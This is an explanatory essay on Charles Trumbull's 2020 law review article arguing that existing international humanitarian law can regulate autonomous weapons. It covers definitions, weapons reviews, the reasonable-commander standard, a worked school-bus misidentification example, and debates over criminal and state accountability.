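# Charles Trumbull's "Autonomous Weapons: How Existing Law Can Regulate Future Weapons"

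## What is the article about, and what does it count as an autonomous weapon?

In *Autonomous Weapons* (2020), an article in the Emory International Law Review, the American lawyer Charles P. Trumbull IV argues that the existing law of armed conflict can govern weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. He reasons that the law places its duties on people, who cannot delegate them to a machine, so whoever develops or uses such a weapon remains responsible for it.

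Most lawyers use "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The "existing law" in the article's title is international humanitarian law (IHL), the treaties and customary rules that govern conduct in armed conflict. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have argued over whether IHL is enough or states need a new treaty to ban or restrict these weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

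Trumbull took part in those talks, serving on US delegations to the CCW both before and after the article appeared. He worked in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser from 2008 to 2013 and again from 2016 to 2024. Since 2024 he has taught law at the University of South Carolina, and in 2025 he advised Ukraine's Ministry of Defense on its policies for autonomous weapons and weapons reviews, the legal checks a state makes on new weapons.

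Trumbull wrote the article in a personal capacity, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review, *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, but his thesis is the one his government was defending in Geneva at the time. This doesn't make the thesis wrong, but it helps explain the article's practical focus. He wants states to stop arguing about a ban and work out how existing rules apply. He returned to the treaty question in a 2024 essay.

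### The rules behind the argument

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, codifies most of the relevant rules. The United States never joined it, but as Schmitt and Thurnher explain in *Out of the Loop* (2013), most of its rules on attacks also reflect customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were inaccurate, but a commander could lawfully fire one at troops in open desert. Firing one at a city was unlawful even if the city held military targets, because nobody could count on the missile to hit those targets and miss the homes around them.

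Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Early in a war, the advantage may justify a strike on a command post that will probably kill five civilians. The same strike offers much less advantage once the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. An attack is judged by what the commander reasonably expected beforehand, so if that was five deaths and the strike killed fifteen, the legal question is still whether five would have been excessive.

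Attackers must also take feasible precautions, meaning whatever is practicable to verify a target and limit harm to civilians. If an attacker could disrupt an enemy headquarters equally well by cutting transmission lines or bombing an electrical substation, and cutting the lines would endanger civilians less, the attacker must cut the lines.

These rules govern the use of weapons. Other rules govern the weapons themselves, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to separate the two. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) list three grounds on which a weapon is unlawful regardless of who fires it or at whom: it can't be aimed at a specific military target; it causes needless suffering, like a shell full of glass shards that an X-ray would miss; or its effects can't be controlled, like those of a released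 virus. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to check new weapons for such defects. Few weapons have them, but a lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner with a rifle.

### The debate as it stood in 2020

The campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2012, eight years before Trumbull's article, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a complete ban. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015) describes what followed. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organizations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Soon afterwards a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, asked states to halt testing and deployment until they had agreed on a legal framework. In May 2014 more than eighty states sent representatives to a first meeting of experts under the CCW.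 In 2016 the CCW's members replaced these informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

Trumbull describes the GGE as deeply divided. The campaign and a growing number of states wanted a preemptive ban or at least new international rules. Ford notes in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017) that fourteen states had publicly endorsed a ban by the spring of 2016. Supporters feared civilian deaths, arms races and an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and no one is held responsible. Many also thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the prospect "morally repugnant". Dozens of people from the AI and robotics industry signed an open letter of warning, and in 2018 Google pledged not to build AI for weapons.

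Most major military powers opposed new rules, saying that existing international humanitarian law already regulates new weapons adequately. This is also Trumbull's thesis, and he devotes most of the article to defending it.

They also said that autonomy might spare civilians, since such weapons could be more discriminating than the ones armies use now. Much of the evidence for this comes from human failures. Schmitt and Thurnher recall the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The case shows that people under stress misread good data, but it doesn't show whether a machine acting alone on the same data would have recognized an airliner. Anderson and colleagues point to Libya in 2011, where crewed NATO aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit moving vehicles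 accurately in a crowded city and the alliance asked for armed drones. But those drones had human pilots on the ground, so the episode is better evidence for aircraft that can stay over the battlefield than for autonomy.

The remaining reply was that nobody could verify or enforce a ban. Trumbull says in his own voice that private companies are developing much of the technology for civilian as well as military use, and that regulating such a fast-moving field would be very hard and probably counterproductive. Anderson and colleagues explain why a ban would be hard to verify. An engineer who can build a weapon that fires unless a human vetoes the shot can probably reprogram it to fire with no veto, and an outside observer could hardly tell the two versions apart. This is a serious problem for any ban on a capability, but less so for limits on use, such as a rule keeping these weapons out of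 cities, because investigators can often establish afterwards where a weapon struck.

Trumbull doubts that the dispute over a ban will deter many states, given how heavily the United States, Russia and China are investing in AI. He writes that IHL accommodated drones, but that technology is now outpacing the law's "more glacial evolution" and machine learning will strain current interpretations. States will have to reconcile a law about human decisions with machines that make some of those decisions.

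### From semi-autonomous to fully autonomous

Trumbull treats autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions, which he borrows from Paul Scharre, an American specialist in autonomous warfare: the relationship between human and machine, the type of task, and the sophistication of the machine's decision-making. A weapon can be highly autonomous on one dimension and much less so on another. An unarmed surveillance drone may navigate and refuel by itself, but those tasks hurt nobody. A landmine needs no operator at the moment it kills, but its decision-making is only a pressure switch.

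Trumbull describes the lower part of the range in the language of Directive 3000.09, a 2012 US Defense Department policy. Anderson and Waxman describe its purpose as reducing the chance and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and steer toward targets, but it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Military writers say such a weapon has a human "in the loop", where the loop is a four-step model of any combat decision (observe, orient, decide, act). Trumbull's example is the SGR A-1, a South Korean sentry system on the border with North Korea. Its sensors identify and track potential targets, but a human must initiate the use of force.

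An autonomous weapon completes the loop without that human step. The Regulatory Review gives Israel's Harpy as the example. *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) describes the Harpy as a drone that destroys enemy radars and can find them by itself once activated. A person decides to launch it, but no one chooses which radar it attacks.

According to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull also envisions "fully autonomous weapons" that take over more of the human's judgment, for instance by assessing military objectives themselves. That is a big step up from the Harpy, which detects the signal a radar gives off. Whether a bridge or a warehouse is a military objective depends on how the enemy is using it and what destroying it would gain at that point in the fighting.

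Other writers classify the same weapons differently. Ford, a US Army lawyer, uses a four-level scale and puts the Harpy on the third level, "largely automated", because it works from criteria that people set in advance and its behavior is generally predictable. He reserves the top level for systems that did not yet exist. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter of a Leiden dissertation, counts South Korea's border systems as autonomous, whereas Trumbull counts the SGR A-1 as semi-autonomous.

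Crootof's approach helps explain such disagreements. She classifies a weapon by what it can do, regardless of how its operators use it. Under her test, a sentry gun that could fire by itself in another mode is autonomous even if a human approves every shot. Trumbull's description of the SGR A-1 could mean either a limit built into the machine or a rule for its operators, and the classification depends on which it is.

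Crootof also objects to a category that Trumbull adopts. He counts a homing munition as semi-autonomous if it searches a confined area for its intended target, because it cannot select an unintended one. Crootof argues that if the munition finds its target after launch by matching features that people specified, it does what autonomous weapons do, since they too will work within preset limits. She compares such weapons to a robot vacuum cleaner, which the owner can either set on a particular dirty spot or leave to clean a whole room by itself. A munition sent to search an area looks much like a vacuum left to clean a room.

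Trumbull avoids the diplomats' term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which he says began as the title of the GGE. He calls it "an artificial and somewhat misleading construct" because nobody agrees on what it covers, it carries political baggage, and it suggests a sharp division between autonomous and other weapons, although autonomy varies by degree and by function. After the definitions he uses "autonomous weapons", which in his usage may include weapons with varying degrees of autonomy across different functions.

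That breadth is defensible in an article about human duties, since commanders owe civilians the same protection whatever the machine can do. But it makes the term less precise, because it covers both a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles and a future machine that judges military objectives. Few people dispute that existing law can regulate the gun, but that conclusion may not hold for the machine. Treaty drafters need a more exact definition. Crootof cites the British Ministry of Defence, which defined autonomous systems as having human-level understanding of a situation, so Britain's stated policy against using autonomous weapons ruled out almost nothing that anyone could build.

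### The plan of the article, and whether it came first

Trumbull gives these definitions in Part II. In Part III he discusses the military benefits of autonomy, its foreseeable uses and the humanitarian concerns. He explains in Part IV why IHL does not prohibit autonomous weapons as a category. In Part V he discusses the problems autonomy creates for a body of law built around human decisions, and in Part VI he applies the main provisions, which cover weapons development, targeting and accountability.

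Trumbull deliberately leaves out the question of whether a future weapon could itself make the judgments that IHL requires of people, which he calls technical and speculative. Yet much of the legal case for a ban depends on the answer. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, was still responding to critics who say that these weapons cannot reliably tell legitimate targets from protected ones. Because he sets the question aside, Trumbull has to answer such critics by relying on the commander's judgment about whether a given weapon is fit for a given place.

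Trumbull's abstract calls the article "the first comprehensive analysis" of how the fundamental principles of IHL can and should apply as warfare changes. That claim is hard to sustain, because Schmitt and Thurnher had already analyzed the rules on distinction, proportionality, precautions and doubt about a target's status one by one. Their analysis expanded on Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), which replied to a Human Rights Watch report within months of its release. They argued that even a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians could lawfully attack tanks in remote desert, so long as its users could keep it there. They also argued that the people who program and launch such weapons remain fully responsible for proportionality.

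Anderson and colleagues reached a similar result a year later. They wrote that legality has always depended on whether the weapon is inherently unlawful and whether the person deploying it follows the rules, and that autonomy changes neither test. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, used international landmine rules as a model for regulating the new weapons.

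Crootof agreed that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, because armed forces already use some of them with little complaint. That shows that not every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons nobody has built. She was also pessimistic about a ban. Eight features seem to help a ban succeed, and she found only one of them, the engagement of civil society, clearly present. But she reached a different conclusion from Trumbull and called for new international regulation at once, by treaty or less formal means.

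The most awkward precedent is Ford's, which offered a "comprehensive, objective discussion" of the international law three years before Trumbull. The topics Ford covers support that description. They include distinction, proportionality, precautions, human control, weapons reviews, command responsibility and state responsibility. Ford also found existing law sufficient, but only for "most types" of these weapons, while Trumbull's title has no such qualification.

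Trumbull can fairly claim to have paid closer attention to the standard by which the law judges commanders. Under international humanitarian law, that standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. According to The Regulatory Review, he worries that this comparison will be unclear until militaries have more experience with autonomous weapons, and that the relevant information will be scattered among programmers, testers, intelligence units and the weapon's own sensors. Schmitt and Thurnher saw part of the problem in 2013, when they wrote that a threshold based on human reasonableness is hard to translate for a machine, but Trumbull devotes a whole Part of his article to it.

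## How does the article apply existing law to weapons that choose their own targets?

Trumbull starts with the rules on weapons themselves. He argues that autonomy alone does not make a weapon inherently indiscriminate or a cause of unnecessary suffering. According to The Regulatory Review, he stresses that a weapon's design matters more under these rules than its effects on one occasion. The rule on suffering is easier to apply. A bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer aimed it, so an autonomous gun with ordinary ammunition raises no new problem under that rule.

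The ban on indiscriminate weapons covers any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that lawyers disagree about how specific the objective must be when a weapon works from a stored target profile. Some accept a class of targets, such as enemy radars, while others require one particular target. On the stricter reading, it would be hard to defend launching Israel's Harpy drone without knowing which radar it would hit, or using most weapons that fit Trumbull's definition. The looser reading fits practice better. Most navies have long used guns that fire at any incoming missile matching a profile, though a missile over open sea is an easy case.

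Weapons that keep learning after launch are harder to defend as lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), a humanitarian organization that promotes IHL, warns that such learning can leave users unable to understand or predict a weapon, which may make it indiscriminate by nature. Trumbull accepts that some unpredictability is inherent in autonomous weapons but denies that this makes them unlawful. They can both be right, because the ICRC's warning applies to only some of the autonomous weapons that Trumbull defends as a general category.

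Wood prefers to ask whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. Under this test, a less predictable weapon has fewer lawful uses. But he sets aside the narrower class of weapons whose learning makes them unpredictable to their users, the class that worries the ICRC most.

### The decision to deploy

Even a lawful weapon must be used lawfully. A soldier with a rifle judges the target just before firing, but with an autonomous weapon the last human judgment may come at launch, hours before the strike. Because the law places its duties on people, Trumbull applies them to that earlier decision. The commander must judge whether the weapon, used in that particular place, will probably hit only lawful targets and not cause excessive harm to civilians, so the weapon doesn't have to assess proportionality itself.

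Wood finds support for this in Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". He argues that only an agent can act, and that a weapon merely executes a process that a person started. He compares it to an artillery shell, which may drift after firing, though nobody thinks the shell decided where to land. The comparison is persuasive about who carried out the attack, but less helpful on whether that person knew enough beforehand, because a shell drifts around a point that someone chose, while a loitering weapon may choose between vehicles miles apart.

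### What a reasonable commander would have done

The reasonable-commander standard allows a range of acceptable choices, and much depends on what the attacker knew at the time. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of a soldier who fires into dense woodland. If she fires blindly because she hears rustling, the attack is probably indiscriminate. It probably isn't if she hears movement while crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned her of an attack from those trees.

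Military lawyers call this focus on available information the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom an American tribunal tried at Nuremberg. Wood points out that under this rule the standard varies with what a fighter can find out. An infantryman clearing a trench can often see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, and must then spare him. A pilot strafing the same trench usually can't see that, so he isn't legally required to make the distinction.

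Applied carelessly, this standard would let a commander escape blame by sending a machine with poor sensors and asking few questions. Trumbull closes part of that loophole in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a post for West Point's Lieber Institute. He writes that the standard also covers information that combatants "reasonably should have", so a commander can't excuse herself by saying she never read the test report. The duty to take feasible precautions also limits her choice of weapon if a more discriminating one is available.

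### Where autonomy strains the standard

Trumbull admits that this standard will be hard to apply to autonomous weapons, partly because they may behave unpredictably after launch, which weakens the link between the decision to deploy and the killing. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to attack tanks and it attacks a tractor because of something it learned that morning. Her decision helped cause the attack, but the outcome is poor evidence of whether she decided badly.

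Another reason is that in 2020 there was little settled practice to compare a commander's decision with. Trumbull suggests that states develop professional norms and national rules of engagement, which are orders on when their forces may use force. That is sensible, but the first users will then write the standard by which others judge them, and they have an incentive to make it lenient.

Experience since then won't apply equally to every setting either. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a commentary by the lawyer Elliot Winter, notes that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Even after years of shooting down drones, militaries would not necessarily know what is reasonable in a street full of people.

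The third difficulty, which Trumbull calls the "distributed knowledge problem", is that relevant information is scattered among different people. For example, a tester might know that the weapon confuses vehicles in heavy rain, a forecaster might know that rain is coming, and an intelligence officer might know that farmers will be moving machinery along the road. Anyone who knew all three facts would refuse to launch. But if nobody has told the commander, her decision to launch may look reasonable given what she knew, and each of the others may have done their job properly.

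The problem makes it hard to assign individual blame, but it is partly organizational, because somebody has to collect the relevant facts and pass them to the commander in a usable form. Buchan thinks the weapons review can do some of this. He imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the conditions for its use. The checklist would give them what the tester knew in the rain example, but not what the forecaster or the intelligence officer knew, because that information didn't exist yet when the review took place.

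### Why testing may not be enough

A reviewer can judge a weapon only on what testing has revealed. Trumbull explains that reviews depend on a weapon behaving consistently and as expected, but that a weapon that learns from its surroundings may behave differently in the field than it did on the test range.

Buchan adds that problems can arise even when a weapon has stopped learning. Developers can't always explain why a neural network gives the answers it does, so a weapon with a good record of telling soldiers from civilians may have succeeded partly by luck. The training data may be incomplete, biased or synthetic, and the weapon may then act unpredictably in a new setting. An enemy may also interfere, for example by changing the appearance of a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Unless technical experts can satisfy the reviewer on these points, Buchan says,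 the reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use or stable environments, require direct human control, or reject it.

The software may also change after the review. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy put tires on its tanks and the opposing force's sensors stopped recognizing them. Engineers might need to correct such a failure within hours. But Army policy requires a new legal review, which a headquarters office normally conducts, when a modification substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

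McKee and Colclough propose letting lawyers in the field do more of these reviews, and they want the Army to decide when retraining counts as a substantial change. This is hard to decide because a system retrained to detect tanks under tires might also start detecting tanks where there are none, even though its purpose hasn't changed. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, while Australia plans to continue legal review throughout an autonomous weapon's life.

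Trumbull considers a universal testing standard impractical because states reveal little about their weapons reviews and would struggle to coordinate. He instead recommends non-binding good practices on quality control, testing, failsafe measures and training, modeled on the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In 2022, the United States and five other countries similarly proposed principles and good practices to the CCW's expert group.

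The state of weapons reviews also lends some support to Trumbull's critics. More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct the reviews it requires. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires them. The case for relying on existing law is weaker if most states appear to ignore the part of it that should identify bad weapons before anyone uses them, though it would be hard to impose one testing standard on states that don't test. Voluntary practices are also likely to attract states that were already careful.

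Testing can also rule out some technologies. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, calls for rigorous testing and governance instead of outright bans. But it judges generative AI and AI agents "highly unsuitable" for weapons because they behave inconsistently and cannot reliably check their own work.

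### One school bus in ten

Trumbull applies his argument most concretely in his 2025 post. He imagines a drone that loiters over a chosen area until it detects an enemy armored vehicle, then dives into the vehicle and explodes. In tests it correctly identifies 99 percent of armored vehicles. It also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armored vehicle and attacks it.

Whether anyone could lawfully use this drone depends heavily on how many buses are nearby. The following calculation uses Trumbull's error rates but is not his. Suppose a group of these drones detects 10 armored vehicles and 50 school buses. They will strike about 10 armored vehicles (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and 5 buses (0.10 × 50 = 5), so about one strike in three will hit a bus. If they detect 10 armored vehicles and only 2 buses, they will strike 0.2 buses on average, and about one strike in fifty will hit a bus. Even then, if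 the errors are independent, there is a 19 percent chance of hitting at least one bus.

The drone is equally accurate in both cases. A commander who knows only that it recognizes 99 percent of its targets knows almost nothing about the danger to civilians. She also needs the rate at which it misidentifies civilian vehicles, which the testers should have, and an estimate of the traffic, which has to come from intelligence. This is another example of the distributed knowledge problem, but here a short briefing could solve it.

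Trumbull then shows how the commander could reduce the danger. She could deploy the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. She could locate schools and program the drone to stay at least 500 feet away from them, since buses are usually parked in school lots overnight. In a town, she could choose a smaller munition to protect people near a real armored vehicle.

Using the drone at night makes a mistaken strike less deadly but doesn't help the drone recognize buses. The exclusion zones reduce the number of buses it encounters. In the calculation above, keeping it away from 48 of the 50 buses would cut the expected number struck from 5 to 0.2. A smaller munition limits harm to bystanders when the drone hits the right target, but does little to protect a bus it hits directly.

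An empty bus is still a civilian object, and the rule of distinction protects it. Trumbull says that night use mainly eases the problem of proportionality. He relies on the exclusion zones to prevent attacks on the buses themselves, and the zones work only if the buses are where he expects. In wartime, some buses might be at a depot or carrying evacuees after dark. A commander who had reason to expect that would have to look for other precautions or choose another weapon.

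The example also makes the commander's task easier by assuming that testers have already found the mistake. A commander can't set exclusion zones to prevent an error that nobody has discovered. Wood notes that some anti-tank weapons identify vehicles by sound or ground vibrations and may confuse tanks with construction or farm machinery. If the tests included school buses but no tractors, the commander might protect every school in the area and still send the weapon over a farm at harvest time, where it could mistake a tractor for a tank.

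### Attacks at an unknown time and place

The ICRC's central objection would apply even to a weapon that recognized every tank correctly. The ICRC agrees with Trumbull that people can't delegate their legal judgments to machines, but draws a less permissive conclusion. In its view, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require a human to assess an attack in its context. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose or know the specific target, or know exactly when or where the strike will happen, so it's hard to see how the user could assess the context.

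Trumbull concedes that circumstances can change after a weapon is launched. A bridge may be a military objective when the weapon takes off but not when it strikes, because the enemy has stopped using it. The status of tanks is easier to judge, since they are military objectives by nature, but the civilians around them still matter. Trumbull describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It might strike one in an open field with no civilians nearby, or one driving through a city. If nobody is watching, the operator may not learn of the danger to civilians in time.

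Trumbull replies that the law has never required certainty. Circumstances can also change between the launch of a long-range missile and its impact, and commanders regularly act on incomplete or faulty information. They need enough information to make a reasonable judgment, which they can get by limiting where the weapon goes, how long it searches and what it attacks. For example, if the whole search area is empty desert, the tank's exact location within it hardly matters.

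The missile comparison is weaker than the rest of the reply. Someone who fires a missile at a fixed target knows where it should land and can study that place beforehand, while the operator of the 24-hour weapon has 100 square miles to study. Trumbull's limits would make that task manageable by reducing the area and the time. They resemble the ICRC's own proposal for legal limits on the duration, geographic scope and scale of use. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether those limits should be binding rules for everyone or depend on the commander's judgment in each case.

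Wood defends the commander's judgment with a harder example. An enemy command center in a city contains mostly soldiers, but also five to ten civilians. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside and slightly endanger an office building next door. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, whom it recognizes by their uniforms, but would probably also shoot three to five civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

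Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimize civilian harm would normally require the commander to use the drone. A critic could object that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near the target, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that the commander has directed both weapons at the command center and that the drone has no intentions of its own.

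The argument is strong for this building, where the drone saves lives compared with the realistic alternative. But the commander knows exactly where the attack will happen and roughly who is inside, so most of the ICRC's objection doesn't apply to the example. The argument is harder to apply to a drone searching for tanks across a county, where a school bus isn't inside any military objective. Wood himself warns that a weapon without limits on time and area could gravely endanger people over a wide region.

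Winter goes further than Trumbull or Wood and favors human supervision throughout the operation. His JURIST commentary quotes an April 2026 text in which the chair of the Geneva expert group calls on states to ensure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, deactivate it in time and keep it within "a defined perimeter". Winter thinks this leaves out the operator's power to intervene. A supervisor could stop a strike on a bus even if no tester had foreseen the error, if she understood the situation and had enough time. But supervision needs a working communications link, and Trumbull lists the ability to operate when communications are poor as one of the main military advantages of autonomy.

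## Who answers for unlawful harm, and have readers accepted the article's answer?

When an unsupervised autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians, investigators have to look for the people who decided to send it. Trumbull argues that people can't delegate their legal duties to a machine, so responsibility moves from the soldier who fires a gun to those who develop and deploy the weapon. According to The Regulatory Review, he concludes that autonomous weapons should not create an accountability gap, although it may be harder to find out what caused a particular wrong.

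That conclusion covers both whether a state broke IHL and owes reparation, and whether a person committed a war crime and should go to prison. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, so an attack can break IHL without anyone having committed a war crime.

### Deliberate, reckless and accidental harm

If a commander or programmer deliberately directs an autonomous weapon against civilians, Trumbull thinks the violation is clear, and few people disagree. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report calling for a ban, Human Rights Watch accepts that a court could convict someone who misused such a weapon to commit a crime, but expects such cases to be rare. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, thinks the evidence would usually survive. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller 2023), he finds it hard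 to imagine that the order or the programming would leave no trace in the machine.

Reckless deployment is a harder case. Suppose a commander has read that her drone attacks one school bus in ten. She knows that buses use a certain road at eight every morning, and she launches the drone over it then to destroy nearby tanks. She doesn't want to kill children, but she knowingly takes the risk. A law that punished only intentional attacks would not cover her. Trumbull expects most cases involving autonomous weapons to lack clear intent, so he proposes asking whether the person acted recklessly. The lower threshold of negligence would also cover a commander who honestly failed to notice the danger, and it would fit badly with a law that allows commanders a range of reasonable choices.

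The Regulatory Review describes Trumbull's proposal as a condition for violations of IHL. The proposal makes more sense as a condition for individual guilt, since a state can violate IHL even if none of its soldiers was reckless.

In the third case, nobody is at fault. The commander has read a thorough test report and chosen an empty area, but the drone destroys a type of tractor that nobody thought to include in the tests. If no one was aware of the danger, no one was reckless, so no one can be convicted under Trumbull's threshold.

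A court can tell the second case from the third only if it has some idea of what a careful commander would have done. The professional norms and rules of engagement that Trumbull recommends would provide that standard. For example, an army might forbid officers to launch a loitering drone until they have read its error rates for civilian vehicles and received a current estimate of traffic. An officer who read both and still launched the drone over a busy road would have little excuse.

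An officer who skipped the briefing would be harder to convict, because recklessness normally requires awareness of the risk and she would have had none. Trumbull judges whether an attack was lawful by what the commander reasonably should have known, but using that standard to decide guilt would punish negligence. The officer could therefore have launched an unlawful attack without committing a war crime, although her army could still punish her for ignoring its rules.

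Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that unpredictable weapons make awareness harder to prove. A commander can hardly accept a risk that she couldn't foresee. Heller replies that this defense doesn't last, because an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can't plead ignorance the next time. This is a good answer for repeat accidents, though it doesn't help the victims of the first one.

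### Does the law punish recklessness?

Additional Protocol I gives Trumbull's threshold some support. Under the protocol, anyone who "wilfully" makes civilians the object of an attack and kills or seriously injures them commits a grave breach, a crime that member states must prosecute. In its commentary on the protocol, the ICRC interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. It describes recklessness as accepting that a result may happen without being certain of it.

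But recklessness is not enough for the grave breach of launching an indiscriminate attack, because the protocol requires the attacker to know that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. A prosecutor could rely on recklessness only by showing that a commander who sent a drone after tanks had made the school bus itself the object of attack, and the commander would deny that.

The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter. Under Article 30, a defendant must have acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. For a consequence such as a death, this means she meant to cause it or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

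In Trumbull's school-bus example, the drones have a 10 percent chance of attacking each bus they encounter. If their errors are independent, a group of drones that encounters 50 buses has a 99.5 percent chance of attacking at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), so a commander who expected that many buses knew almost for certain that the drones would attack one. With two buses, the risk is 19 percent. A commander who accepted that risk may well have been reckless, but she didn't know that the drones would attack a bus, so Article 30 would probably protect her.

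Even the commander who expected 50 buses might escape conviction, because the commander was aiming at tanks. The statute's main crime of this kind is "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo 2025) that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent.

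Heller notes that recklessness is sometimes enough for criminal liability under customary law, and states can punish reckless killing in their own courts. Trumbull's threshold is therefore a defensible reading of Additional Protocol I, but the International Criminal Court could usually apply it only if the law changed. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I or the court's Rome Statute, so American prosecutors would have to find a basis for the threshold in US military law.

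### When the state answers instead

Trumbull also suggests relying more on state responsibility, which doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. SIPRI (2022) explains that a state could be responsible when its agent violates any IHL rule in developing or using an autonomous weapon. This helps with the distributed knowledge problem, because the tester, the forecaster and the intelligence officer all work for the same state, which can't easily use their lack of communication as an excuse.

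The harder problem is that a state is responsible only if it broke a rule, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks one. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines a military base with an automated defense system that scans for armed people behaving suspiciously nearby. One night, villagers carrying machetes flee an attack and run toward the base. They ignore the lights and audio warnings, and the system identifies them as a threat. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile and the commander authorizes fire. In the other, the system fires without human approval.

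Some scholars treat distinction as an objective rule, under which the state has broken the law because its forces attacked civilians. Others think "directing" an attack implies some intent, so a reasonable mistake about who the villagers were would mean there was no violation. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in court decisions and state practice, including a 2005 award by the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia.

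If the second view is right, state responsibility doesn't cover accidents in which no one was at fault. Trumbull's emphasis on what a commander reasonably believed supports the same conclusion. His argument for holding the state responsible is stronger where the armed forces had the necessary information and failed to use it.

Pacholska replies that this uncertainty is older than AI. Her example supports this, since the same question arises when the sentries make the mistake. She suggests treating future weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation as agents of the state. That would attribute the weapons' acts to the state, but it would not settle whether a reasonable mistake broke the law.

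Victims would also need somewhere to bring a claim. Human Rights Watch explains that the US military is immune from lawsuits over its policy decisions, wartime combat and acts in foreign countries. Its contractors share much of that protection if they build a weapon to government specifications and don't deliberately mislead the military. States sometimes pay victims without admitting responsibility, but they do so after obvious violations as well as honest mistakes, so a payment is weak evidence of whether a state thinks it broke the law.

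### The wider argument over the gap

Most of the literature on the accountability gap is not a response to Trumbull. Human Rights Watch and Crootof made their arguments before his article appeared. Heller and Bo wrote afterwards, but Heller doesn't mention him when discussing accountability, nor does Bo when replying to Heller. Their disagreements still bear on whether his answer works.

Human Rights Watch argues that almost everyone would escape responsibility under the existing rules. Programmers and manufacturers might not foresee what the weapon would do. Command responsibility, the doctrine that punishes superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, wouldn't apply, because a robot has no intentions and so can't commit the underlying crime. Even if courts ignored that obstacle, a commander might lack the technical knowledge to anticipate the attack or the time to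 stop it.

Trumbull's approach partly answers this. If the robot is a weapon and not a subordinate, the commander is responsible for her own decision to launch it, and a prosecutor can prosecute her without relying on command responsibility. But that doesn't help when she had no reason to foresee the attack. Human Rights Watch also wants punishment, to deter future crimes and to show victims that a court has condemned someone, which compensation from a state can't fully do.

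Crootof goes further, arguing that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations that no human intended or recklessly risked, and that nobody should face criminal punishment for them. She would instead hold states responsible for "war torts", by analogy with the civil law that makes people pay for harm even when they have committed no crime. She and Trumbull agree that criminal law has limits and that states should answer for some of the harm it doesn't cover. Whether an accountability gap remains depends partly on whether state responsibility counts as accountability. Crootof's proposal would cover more accidents than Trumbull's if it made states pay for reasonable mistakes.

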